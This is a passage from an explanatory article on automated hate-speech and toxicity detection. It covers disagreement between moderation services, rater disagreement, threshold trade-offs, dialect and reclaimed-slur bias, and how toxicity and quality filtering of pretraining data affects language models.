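| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
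| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's service was the most lenient about "woke people" and the second strictest about Christians. That could be a defensible policy, since many definitions of hate speech cover religion but not political attitudes. Across the systems, scores generally varied less for race, gender and sexual orientation than for education, class and special interests.

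The systems disagree somewhat less than the gaps in their scores suggest, because they use their scales differently. Mistral's service appeared to flag sentences above 0.63 and OpenAI's above 0.40, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence it scored at 0.5. The general language models had no fixed threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly everything that contained certain slurs, whatever score they gave it.

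The sharpest disagreements were over sentences like "All [slur] are great people". Claude gave such sentences scores of 0.86 to 1.00 when they contained racial slurs, particularly those against Black people, while OpenAI's moderation service gave them 0.02 to 0.14. Claude apparently treated the slur as harmful in itself, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the praise. Either decision is defensible. Mistral's service gave more than 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, which contain no slur, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Praise for the Klan breaks a rule against supporting hate groups but not a rule against attacking people.

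Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to see what each would do by default. Each model's answers changed little when the request was reworded, so the differences between models were not random noise. A detailed policy would probably resolve some of these differences. When Majumdar and colleagues gave two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the full Bluesky policy, the models usually chose the same label.

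The study has no human ratings to show which detector was right, and its models date from 2024. People also rarely write hatred in such neat sentences. But it shows that two sites with the same rule against hate speech could treat the same post quite differently because they bought different software. In *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching told the Annenberg School for Communication that the big platforms don't disclose which models they use but are "highly likely" to be using or seriously considering systems like these.

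### When human raters disagree

Human raters disagree too, but datasets usually record only a single label or an average for each comment, which hides the disagreement. Suppose ten people rate two comments from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). They all find the first a little rude and rate it 0.5. The second is a joke about immigrants, which five rate 0 and five rate 1. Both comments average 0.5, so a classifier trained on the averages learns to treat them alike. But nobody would mind much what a moderator did with the first comment, while any decision about the second would seem plainly wrong to half the raters.

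Averaging can also hide a minority's ratings. If only two of the ten raters are immigrants, and they rate the joke 1 while the others rate it 0, its average is 0.2 and it looks harmless. This is a realistic worry, since group members and outsiders disagreed on more than a quarter of the posts in *ModelCitizens*. A majority vote discards even more information, because it records a two-to-one split among three raters the same way as a unanimous rating.

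High agreement among annotators can be misleading. In *HateDay*, all three annotators chose the same label for 93.4% of the tweets, but most tweets are obviously harmless. The annotators disagreed about the remaining 6.6%, more than nine times the share they labelled hateful (0.7%). They were also more likely to have disagreed about the hateful tweets that detectors missed than about other hateful tweets.

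Tonneau and colleagues reduced disagreement by giving annotators long instructions and training them until they agreed well enough. This produces consistent labels, but the annotators then agree on how to apply the instructions and may still differ about whether a tweet is hateful. Hartmann and colleagues would rather keep the disagreement, with datasets that record how different groups of raters voted and scores that reflect how far people agree. A moderator could then see that a comment was contested and ask someone who knows the community. Better data can't remove the conflict, though, because the moderator must still leave the comment up or take it down.

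Replacing the raters with language models doesn't remove it either. *xList-Hate* (2026) describes earlier research in which the models showed their own biases, which came from training. A single model will at least be consistent, but that may only mean that its bias always runs in the same direction.

### Choosing the threshold

Even when everyone agrees about what is toxic, a good detector can flag more harmless comments than toxic ones. Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 comments, of which 2% are toxic, and the detector catches 90% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the proportion of toxic comments is realistic. The detector would flag 18,000 toxic comments and 49,000 harmless ones.

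- Of the 20,000 toxic comments, it flags 18,000 and misses 2,000.
- Of the 980,000 harmless comments, it flags 49,000.

That makes 67,000 flags, of which 18,000, or 27%, are right. The detector rarely flags a harmless comment, but harmless comments outnumber toxic ones 49 to 1. On a test set that was half toxic, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. This is one reason a detector can do very well in laboratory tests but disappoint on a real site.

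The site could raise the threshold. Suppose the detector then catches only 70% of the toxic comments but wrongly flags just 0.5% of the harmless ones. It now flags 14,000 toxic comments and 4,900 harmless ones, so 74% of its flags are right. It wrongly flags 44,100 fewer harmless comments than before, but misses 4,000 more toxic ones.

It could also have people check the flags before removing anything. If a reviewer takes 30 seconds per comment and judges 95% of them correctly, the options compare like this:

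| Method | Toxic removed | Toxic left up | Harmless removed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, no review | 18,000 | 2,000 | 49,000 | 0 |
| High threshold, no review | 14,000 | 6,000 | 4,900 | 0 |
| Low threshold, with review | 17,100 | 2,900 | 2,450 | 558 |
| High threshold, with review | 13,300 | 6,700 | 245 | 158 |

At either threshold, reviewers keep most of the harmless comments from being removed. With the high threshold, they remove about 84 toxic comments per hour. Lowering the threshold lets them remove another 3,800 but takes 400 more hours, so they remove fewer than ten more comments for each extra hour. A site might still pay for the extra hours if one missed threat could be disastrous.

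In *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, moderators who reviewed the most suspicious 1% of tweets, about 9,200 a day, could find 60% of the hate speech. Reviewing ten times as many would raise that only to 76%. For most of the languages and countries in *HateDay*, reviewing 1% of tweets would find only 20% to 40% of the hate, and finding more than 80% would require reviewing at least 10%. For English, 10% was 5.1 million tweets a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take more than 5,000 people working eight hours a day.

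Newer models are more accurate but still make many errors. If Gemini 3.5 performed on a million Bluesky posts as it did on the random sample, it would correctly flag about 18,000, wrongly flag about 15,000 and miss about 9,000 harmful ones.

The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged comment. Discourse suggests asking writers to reconsider when a draft scores above 0.85 on Perspective, and alerting moderators when a published post scores above 0.9. A needless question takes a few seconds of the writer's time, so the site can ask it more often. Automatic deletion would need a higher threshold than either.

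Some detectors also give a confidence score, which could help a site decide what to send to a human. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two systems, Jev and Laya, that can take a written policy as input but return a choice or a probability instead of an explanation. In several tests, Jev's confidence scores helped identify its likely mistakes, although they did not consistently match how often it was right. Laya's scores were less useful.

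Sites can also put a cheap detector in front of an expensive one. OpenAI does this for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Its small, fast classifiers select text for a slower reasoning model to examine. In the invented example, the low-threshold detector would pass 67,000 comments to the language model instead of a million. At the price of running Gemini 3.5 on the Bluesky posts, checking them would cost roughly $440 to $820 rather than $6,500 to $12,250. But the language model would never check the 2,000 toxic comments that the first detector missed, and moderators would see them only if readers reported them.

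## Checking whose speech is flagged by mistake

In the invented example of a million comments, the low-threshold detector wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. That figure is an average, and the rate can be much higher for some writers than for others. Suppose 10% of the comments come from people who write in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Their comments are toxic as often as anyone else's (2%), and the detector catches 90% of the toxic comments from either group. But it wrongly flags 14% of the dialect writers' harmless comments and only 4% of everyone else's. If the site deletes whatever the detector flags, the result looks like this:

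| | Dialect writers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Toxic comments removed | 1,800 | 16,200 |
| Toxic comments missed | 200 | 1,800 |
| Harmless comments removed | 13,720 | 35,280 |
| Comments left on the site | 84,480 | 848,520 |

The dialect writers posted 10% of the comments, but 28% of the wrongly removed comments were theirs. They lose one harmless comment in seven, compared with one in 25 for everybody else. Flags on their comments are also less reliable, with 12% correct against 31% for other people's comments. Readers would hardly notice the loss, because the dialect writers' share of the remaining text falls only to about 9.1%. The overall error rate is still 5%, which doesn't show the difference between the two groups.

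### Raters who don't know the dialect

In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday" and is not an insult. Perspective once gave the second sentence a toxicity score of 0.06 and the first a score of 0.95. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced such errors to the people who label training data.

"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" (Sap et al., 2019) examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which crowdworkers had labelled for abuse. The more strongly a tweet's wording suggested African American English, the more often raters had called it offensive or abusive (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced this pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English,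 but only 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. For the other classifier, the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%.

The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Raters had labeled most of the tweets in that collection offensive, especially those in African American English, so a classifier that applied the label too readily usually matched the raters. The true rate of wrongful flags may be even higher than 46.3%, because the same raters decided which tweets counted as inoffensive.

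The researchers had to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words, which is unreliable. But they also tried the classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their own race in a survey, and those by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labelled "offensive". They assumed that neither group's tweets were more toxic on average, and acknowledged that they had not tested this. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same bias in all five datasets they examined.

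Sap and colleagues then tested whether raters would judge tweets differently if they knew more about the author. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 1,351 tweets. They showed some workers only the tweet, showed others its likely dialect as well, and prompted the rest to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet judged that African American English tweets could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. This fell to 33.1% among workers who saw the dialect and 30.1% among those who got the race prompt.

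The tweets were the same, so part of the original gap must have come from missing context. That doesn't prove the lower ratings were more accurate. Three quarters of the workers who gave their race were white, and some may have lowered their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Toxicity ratings also vary with raters' beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the judgements of raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs than to those of other raters. The high-scoring raters were less likely than others to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic, as Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*.

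### Identity words, reclaimed slurs and quotations

A classifier can also learn a misleading association from accurate labels. Suppose 80 of the 100 training comments containing the word "gay" are abusive, compared with only 10% of all training comments. The classifier then treats the word itself as strong evidence of abuse and raises the score of any comment containing it, including "my gay brother got married on Saturday".

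Perspective still had this problem in 2026. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a repeat of the earlier *HateBench* tests, it correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one whose writer was glad to be gay. Other companies' detectors have similar faults. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate. The same services missed a lot of hatred expressed in coded language.

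Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify, because the same word is an insult when outsiders use it. "Queer", a mild example, was a term of abuse that gay people adopted as a name for themselves. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 test in which four detectors handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly judged only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, probably because training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs. They also cite a study in which many American drag queens' Twitter accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens trade mock insults to toughen each other against real ones.

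Toxicity detectors can flag slang even when it contains no slur. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two classifiers on a collection of harmless queer slang. One, used to filter web text for the Dolma training dataset, flagged 7.81% of the collection. The other, a version of HateBERT, flagged 31.16%.

Detectors can also flag people for quoting abuse, like the moderator in the earlier example who was explaining a deletion. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues found that the commercial services flagged too much counter-speech, in which people challenge abuse and often quote it.

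### Language models as judges

Current language models seem much less likely to flag a sentence by mistake because of the group it names. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four models 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Because only the group changed, any difference in the verdicts had to come from its name. The differences in wrongful flags found in the full set of test sentences largely disappeared in this comparison. They had come mostly from reclaimed slurs, which the full set includes for only some of the groups.

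The models did make unequal mistakes when they failed to flag hateful text. Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as not hateful, but classed the same sentence as hateful when it named any other group. In their explanations, the models tended to treat hostility to women as personal dislike. The gap remained when Wang and Song gave the models a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. The test sentences are short and tidy and have been public since 2021, so the models may have seen them in training and may do worse on real posts.

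Dialect shows a similar shift from wrongful flags to missed harm. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators, using GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 harmful and harmless requests in five dialects. The filters included NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier, and OpenAI's moderation service, which is built on GPT-4o.

| | Standard American English | African American English | Chicano English | Jamaican English |
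|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T: harmless requests flagged | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% | 8.0% |
| OpenAI: harmless requests flagged | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI: harmful requests caught | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T scored a request for a picture of a boy doing a skateboard trick at 0.05 in standard English and 0.92 in African American English. To check whether it was only reacting to unusual spelling, the researchers added random typing errors that moved the text's embedding about as far as the dialect had, and the score was 0.04. OpenAI's service almost never flagged harmless requests in any dialect, but it caught slightly fewer harmful requests when they were written in dialect. No native speakers checked the dialect rewrites, so the exact figures may not hold for real writers.

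The language models that researchers have tested still judge reclaimed slurs poorly. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing the n-word, a homophobic slur or "bitch", and compared the results with the judgments of people from the groups concerned. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, almost all of them did worse than chance. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been 59% accurate. Only two systems exceeded that accuracy, and only after receiving explicit definitions.

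These are mostly 2024 models, and newer ones may do better. The comparison also put them at a slight disadvantage, because the raters were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. More importantly, the raters often disagreed with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from six to nine people per slur. Their agreement on whether a post reclaimed the slur ranged from 0.05 to 0.18, not far above chance, so no system could have agreed closely with the raters as a group.

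In the same ratings, each rater said whether they would want a post reported if its author were a member of the group, and again if the author were an outsider. Perspective scored posts with the n-word much as raters did when they imagined an outsider. Its score differed from the share of raters who wanted the post reported by 0.14 on average when they imagined an outsider, and by 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. None of these posts scored below 0.40.

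### The C4 word list

These errors also affect the text that language models learn from. The makers of C4, one of the web collections whose toxic pages Mendu and colleagues counted, used a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting such words. They discarded every page that contained even one word from the list, such as "sex".

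*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without its word blocklist. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. That is less than 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of these pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, religion or baby care.

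To estimate the dialect of each page, Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. The model had learned which words were common in places where the census recorded many Black, Hispanic or white residents. It gave the probability that a page was written in each of four varieties of English, and Dodge and colleagues assigned the page to the most likely one.

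| Estimated variety | Pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

After filtering, 97.8% of the pages were in white-aligned English and 0.07% in African American English. The list accounts for only part of the low share of African American English, because the dialect was already very rare before filtering.

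Among identity terms, words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", had the strongest association with removal, ahead of words for race and ethnicity. The study did not report removal rates for these terms. In samples of the discarded pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and some of these were about same-sex marriage. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to catch.

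The dialect figures are less reliable than they look. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to check C4 pages that the same statistical model had labeled as African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the pages to which the model gave a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23.0% of those above 90%. Many of the mislabeled pages were lists of search terms and names of musicians such as Lil Wayne, so some of the supposed dialect that the word list removed was probably spam.

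The bias still appears with better measurement. Deas and colleagues used another program to look for 17 grammatical features of African American English, such as "he running" for "he is running", and all of them were rarer after filtering with the word list. "He running" declined more than most, so the filter changed which kind of African American English remained as well as how much.

### Quality filters

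Makers of quality filters typically train a classifier to distinguish text from a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages. They then keep the pages that most resemble the trusted source. These filters don't look for abuse, so they can remove sensible writing because it reads the way people talk in Atlanta or Kingston.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) tested a copy of GPT-3's training-data filter on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter favoured articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas, and its scores did not correspond to factual reliability or literary acclaim. *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) used the self-descriptions on millions of websites to see whose pages ten filters would keep. Some quality filters in practice selected certain topics, and filters meant to keep only English removed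 English pages from some parts of the world.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality, and most were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American English. The difference was largest for social media posts and song lyrics. They estimate that African American English makes up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

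Keeping more dialect text would not automatically help. The researchers judged that more than a quarter of the dialect texts in C4 might be unsuitable for a model to imitate and might reinforce stereotypes. Some came from companies' social media accounts imitating the dialect. This estimate is shaky, however, because even the three native speakers hardly agreed about which texts were stereotyped.

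In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) studied who is mentioned in the text that filters remove, rather than who wrote it. They surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that recent reports contain less information about filtering than older ones. They also ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted the named people in the sentences or documents that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

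| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

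The toxicity filters generally removed more mentions of women, while the quality filters removed more mentions of men. The C4 word list slightly reduced women's share of the named people, from 21.5% to 21.2%. Pornographic actors were the largest occupation among the Western women removed, so part of the gap comes from the filter working as intended. But the word list cannot distinguish a pornographic page from a news report about the same actor.

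The quality filters were poor at removing abuse. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that the toxicity filters had marked as harmful. Relying on it for safety would have slightly raised the proportion of harmful text.

### Auditing a filter

A site or developer can check a filter for these problems before using it:

1. Choose the groups to compare, and collect a random sample of each group's text from the place where the filter will run. Authors' own descriptions of themselves are better evidence than an estimate of dialect from their words.
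2. Ask several people who know the dialect or community to label each text without seeing the filter's verdict, and keep the individual votes.
3. Run the filter at the threshold it will really use. For each group, work out what share of harmless text it flags and what share of harmful text it misses.
4. Change one thing at a time, such as the group's name or the dialect, and see whether the verdict changes.
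5. Compare each group's share of the text before and after filtering.

An audit needs a large enough sample to distinguish a real gap in wrongful flags from chance. In the invented example, the true gap is ten percentage points. An audit of 50 harmless comments from each group would measure it with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the gap could easily look like chance. With 500 from each group, the margin would be about 3.5 points.

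Measuring missed abuse takes far more work, because abuse is rare. If 2% of comments are toxic, an auditor has to label 10,000 random comments to find about 200 toxic ones. With three raters and 30 seconds a comment, that takes 250 hours for each group. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the online safety company Tuteliq, show why audits should still measure missed abuse. A filter that doesn't work in a language may flag nothing in it. Its speakers then appear to be treated most fairly, even though nobody removes the abuse aimed at them.

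Tests with rewritten sentences, as in the fourth step, are easy to run and show what causes a difference, but they don't show how often that difference occurs on a real site. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) proposes checking language models both for stability across languages and dialects and for agreement with people. Using both checks guards against a model that is consistent but wrong.

### Remedies and their costs

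The easiest remedy is to tell raters which dialect they are reading, as Sap and colleagues did. But *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such prompts can reinforce raters' prejudices instead of suppressing them. The dialect label may also be wrong, for example if a program labels a list of rappers' names as African American English.

Recruiting raters from the group addresses the cause of the problem more directly, but it is slow and expensive. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues received 54 applications and 21 completed sets of ratings. They paid each person $45 to rate 100 posts, so six ratings of each post cost $2.70, and 10,000 posts would cost $27,000. The raters also have to read a lot of abuse directed at people like themselves. And because they disagree, a site that reduces their votes to one label will still overrule many of them.

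Adding dialect text to the training data can work very well in the laboratory. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on standard English alone, its accuracy averaged 95% but was 68% for the worst-served group. Training on equal amounts of six varieties raised the worst-served group's accuracy to 99.95%. Even when 1% of the examples were in dialect (about 40, judging by the size of their collection), the gap in wrongful flags nearly vanished. However, a single model wrote both the training and test sentences, so the classifier only had to learn that model's version of each dialect. Real writers vary more, and the researchers consider it impractical to assemble a balanced collection of real text.

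Where such text is scarce, a developer can change the training instead. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) uses adversarial training, in which one part of the system learns to predict the dialect and the classifier learns to detect abuse while making the dialect hard to predict. The classifier may also learn to ignore real signs of abuse, since people insult each other in dialect too.

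A moderator using a language model can add a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed slurs are allowed. Chance and Chang tried this with ShieldGemma, and its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the model had mostly become more lenient. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hateful ones, so some real abuse would get through. Adding definitions made two other models, Llama 3 and WildChat, less accurate.

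Knowing who wrote a post would help more than any definition. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that estimates from a tweet and its author's profile whether the author is LGBTQ+, then uses that estimate to judge slurs in Italian and Spanish. It did about as well as an ordinary classifier without that estimate. That result is a weak reason to compile a list of people's probable sexual orientations, which could be dangerous if it leaked.

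For training data, Dodge and colleagues recommend giving up word lists altogether. For C4, this would bring back about 30 million pages, roughly nine million of them in the largely sexual clusters. A developer who doesn't want those pages needs a better filter and has to audit it too.

A site could also set a higher threshold for comments in dialect. Suppose the detector then wrongly flags 4% of the dialect writers' harmless comments instead of 14%, but catches 75% of their toxic comments instead of 90%. The site keeps 9,800 more harmless comments and misses only 300 more toxic ones, but many of the people who read those 300 will be dialect speakers themselves. The site also has to guess which writers use the dialect, and abusive users could learn to imitate it.

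Human review avoids that loosening of the rules. The detector flags 15,520 of the dialect writers' comments, which would take one reviewer 129 hours to check at 30 seconds each. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, about 13,000 harmless comments and 90 toxic ones stay up. This only works if the reviewer knows the dialect. A reviewer who reads it as the 2019 crowdworkers did would confirm many of the detector's mistakes.

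## Removing toxic text from training data

To keep toxic text out of a model's pretraining data, a developer scores every page with a detector and removes those that score above a chosen threshold. The developer then trains one model on the remaining pages and another on the whole collection, and compares the two. Filtering methods vary, and Stranisci and Hardmeier found eight types in the technical reports they surveyed.

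A model trained on filtered data has also seen less text, so differences between it and an unfiltered model may not come from removing toxicity. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of small models, controls for this. About 3.4% of the sentences in its training data were toxic or hateful, and removing them made the model much less biased and slightly less capable. Removing the same number of harmless sentences reduced the model's ability just as much but its bias less. The loss of ability therefore came from having less text, while the drop in bias came mainly from removing the toxic sentences.

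The developer also has to decide whether to remove the whole page that contains abuse, only the abusive passage, or single tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model processes and predicts. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pages of 1,000 words each, and 50 of the pages each end with a 40-word abusive comment from a reader. Removing those pages discards 50,000 words, 48,000 of them harmless. Removing only the comments discards 2,000 words, and removing only the insults might discard 200.

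Removing only the toxic part of a document requires a detector that can locate it, and leaves gaps in the text. For example, a reply such as "What a disgusting thing to say about nurses" makes little sense without the comment it answers. A developer could instead rewrite the comment, as *Safety Pretraining* (2025) does with unsafe web text.

### Trigger phrases

An early alternative to word lists used a language model to find pages that expressed hateful views without using any listed words. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote "trigger phrases" that summed up views they wanted to remove, such as "Social justice warriors hate the white race." They used the model to calculate how likely each phrase was to follow the opening of each page. This example is much more likely after a white supremacist essay than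 after a recipe. They removed a page if any phrase scored above a set threshold.

The researchers first used a word list to remove slurs and explicit content, which shrank the collection by 3.7%. Eleven colleagues then read samples of the text that the method had marked to remove or keep.

| Readers' judgement | Proposed for removal | Proposed for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.4% | 0.7% |
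| Discusses or opposes harm | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| Harmless | 83.2% | 92.7% |
| Unreadable or not in English | 1.6% | 5.9% |

Harmful pages were 14 times as common among the pages marked for removal, so the method did find them. But it would also have discarded nearly nine harmless pages for each harmful one.

At their worst, models trained on the filtered collection produced less toxic text than models trained on everything or on text filtered with the word list alone. On two standard language tests, they did slightly worse than the unfiltered model but better than the word-list model. The second result is odd, because the trigger phrases were applied after the same word list and removed more text. Apparently the pages they removed had hurt performance on these tests.

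Ngo and colleagues suspected that the tests rewarded toxicity, since 2.3% of the examples in one test contained words from the list. But the unfiltered model still scored higher when they removed those examples, so filtering seems to have caused some real loss of ability.

The method also depends on someone thinking of the right phrases. Phrases about politics found more harmful text than phrases about sexism or homophobia, perhaps because the collection contained so much news. A government could just as easily write phrases that sum up its opponents' views and use them to remove most of the text expressing those views from a model's training data.

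### HarmFormer

A detector that can distinguish promoting harm from discussing it should wrongly remove fewer pages. Mendu and colleagues built one, HarmFormer, by training a classifier on 253,000 web pages that GPT-4o had labelled as safe, topical (discussing harm without promoting it) or toxic. It classifies each page separately for five kinds of harm, including sexual content and illegal activity, and can process up to 1,024 tokens of a page. By GPT-4o's labels, 88% of the pages it marked as toxic were toxic, and it found 81% of the toxic pages. For hate and violence, the figures were only 59% and 44%, and many of the false alarms were news reports.

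HarmFormer is much cheaper to run over a large collection than GPT-4o, but it has also learned GPT-4o's mistakes. As with GPT-4o, a larger share of its flags would be wrong on the ordinary web than in the test. Still, many developers have used a worse tool, Perspective. On the 491 pages that specialists labelled by hand, it found only 51% of the toxic pages, while GPT-4o found 79%.

Mendu and colleagues also built a test called HAVOC from 10,376 snippets of web pages. They cut each snippet off where a toxic continuation seemed likely and had six language models from 2024 continue it. GPT-4o labeled 26.7% of the results toxic. The share was 76% when the opening was toxic, 12% when it discussed a harmful subject neutrally and 10% when it was safe. The 76% is probably too high, because GPT-4o labeled the opening and continuation together, so a harmless continuation of a toxic opening could still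 be counted as toxic.

These models clearly had problems, but the researchers had not yet trained a model on pages filtered with HarmFormer. HarmFormer's accuracy as a detector doesn't show how such a model would behave.

### What filtering does to a model

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each (the numbers adjusted during training) to see how choices about training data affect the result. For the toxicity experiments, they used a version of C4 made without its word-list filter, scored the pages with Perspective and tried five thresholds for removing them. They then trained each model further on question-answering tasks and compared its scores with those of a model pretrained on all the pages.

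| Perspective threshold | Text kept | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity. An opposite filter removed the 8% of text with the lowest toxicity scores. The model trained on what remained was the best at recognising toxicity on every dataset, and its question-answering score rose by 1.7%. A company that wants a model for moderating comments might therefore do better to keep toxic text in the training data.

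The quality filter that Longpre and colleagues tested had almost the opposite effects of toxicity filters. It gave high scores to pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of the text raised question-answering scores by 2.5%, and removing 54% still raised them by 0.7%. But the filter also made models produce more toxic text.

One reason may be that toxicity and quality often go together. A well-edited novel can contain murder, swearing and sex, and books scored high on both toxicity and quality. When books were removed from another collection, the Pile, models trained on the rest produced 6.2% less toxic text but did 2.7% worse at answering questions. Removing Wikipedia, only 2% of the collection, raised toxic output by 4.2%. The overlap between toxicity and quality can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing the *highest*-quality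 text from C4 also made the model more toxic.

The researchers used Perspective both to filter the pages and to score the models' output, so some of the reduction in toxicity may be illusory. The evidence that filtering made the models worse at recognizing toxicity is stronger, because the researchers tested this on datasets with other definitions of toxicity.

Even the advantage of quality filters may disappear with larger models and longer training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Small models learned best from filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters learned more from the unfiltered sample if they were trained for long enough. Adding pages whose words were in random order also eventually improved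 a model of that size, perhaps because a scrambled page about France still contains the word "Paris".

For the full Common Crawl collection, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without a filter would become the better choice at around 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, so quality filters are still worth using. They judged the models mainly by how well they predicted text, along with some standard question-answering tests, and a model can improve at both while becoming more abusive. Fluent racist essays also pose a risk that scrambled pages don't, because a model can learn to imitate the opinions in them.

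### Training on 4chan

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually give it further training, called post-training, to make it follow instructions and discourage harmful answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering "not safe for work" content out of the pretraining data and then a separate round of safety training. A model that is toxic after pretraining could still be a good starting point if post-training could easily suppress its toxicity.

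Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this idea with Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained versions of it on C4 plus text from 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Every version had the same amount of C4, the clean text. They trained each version twice, on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

They expected the 4chan text to help because of how a model stores concepts. While it reads, a model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its greatest overlap with any other concept *j*:

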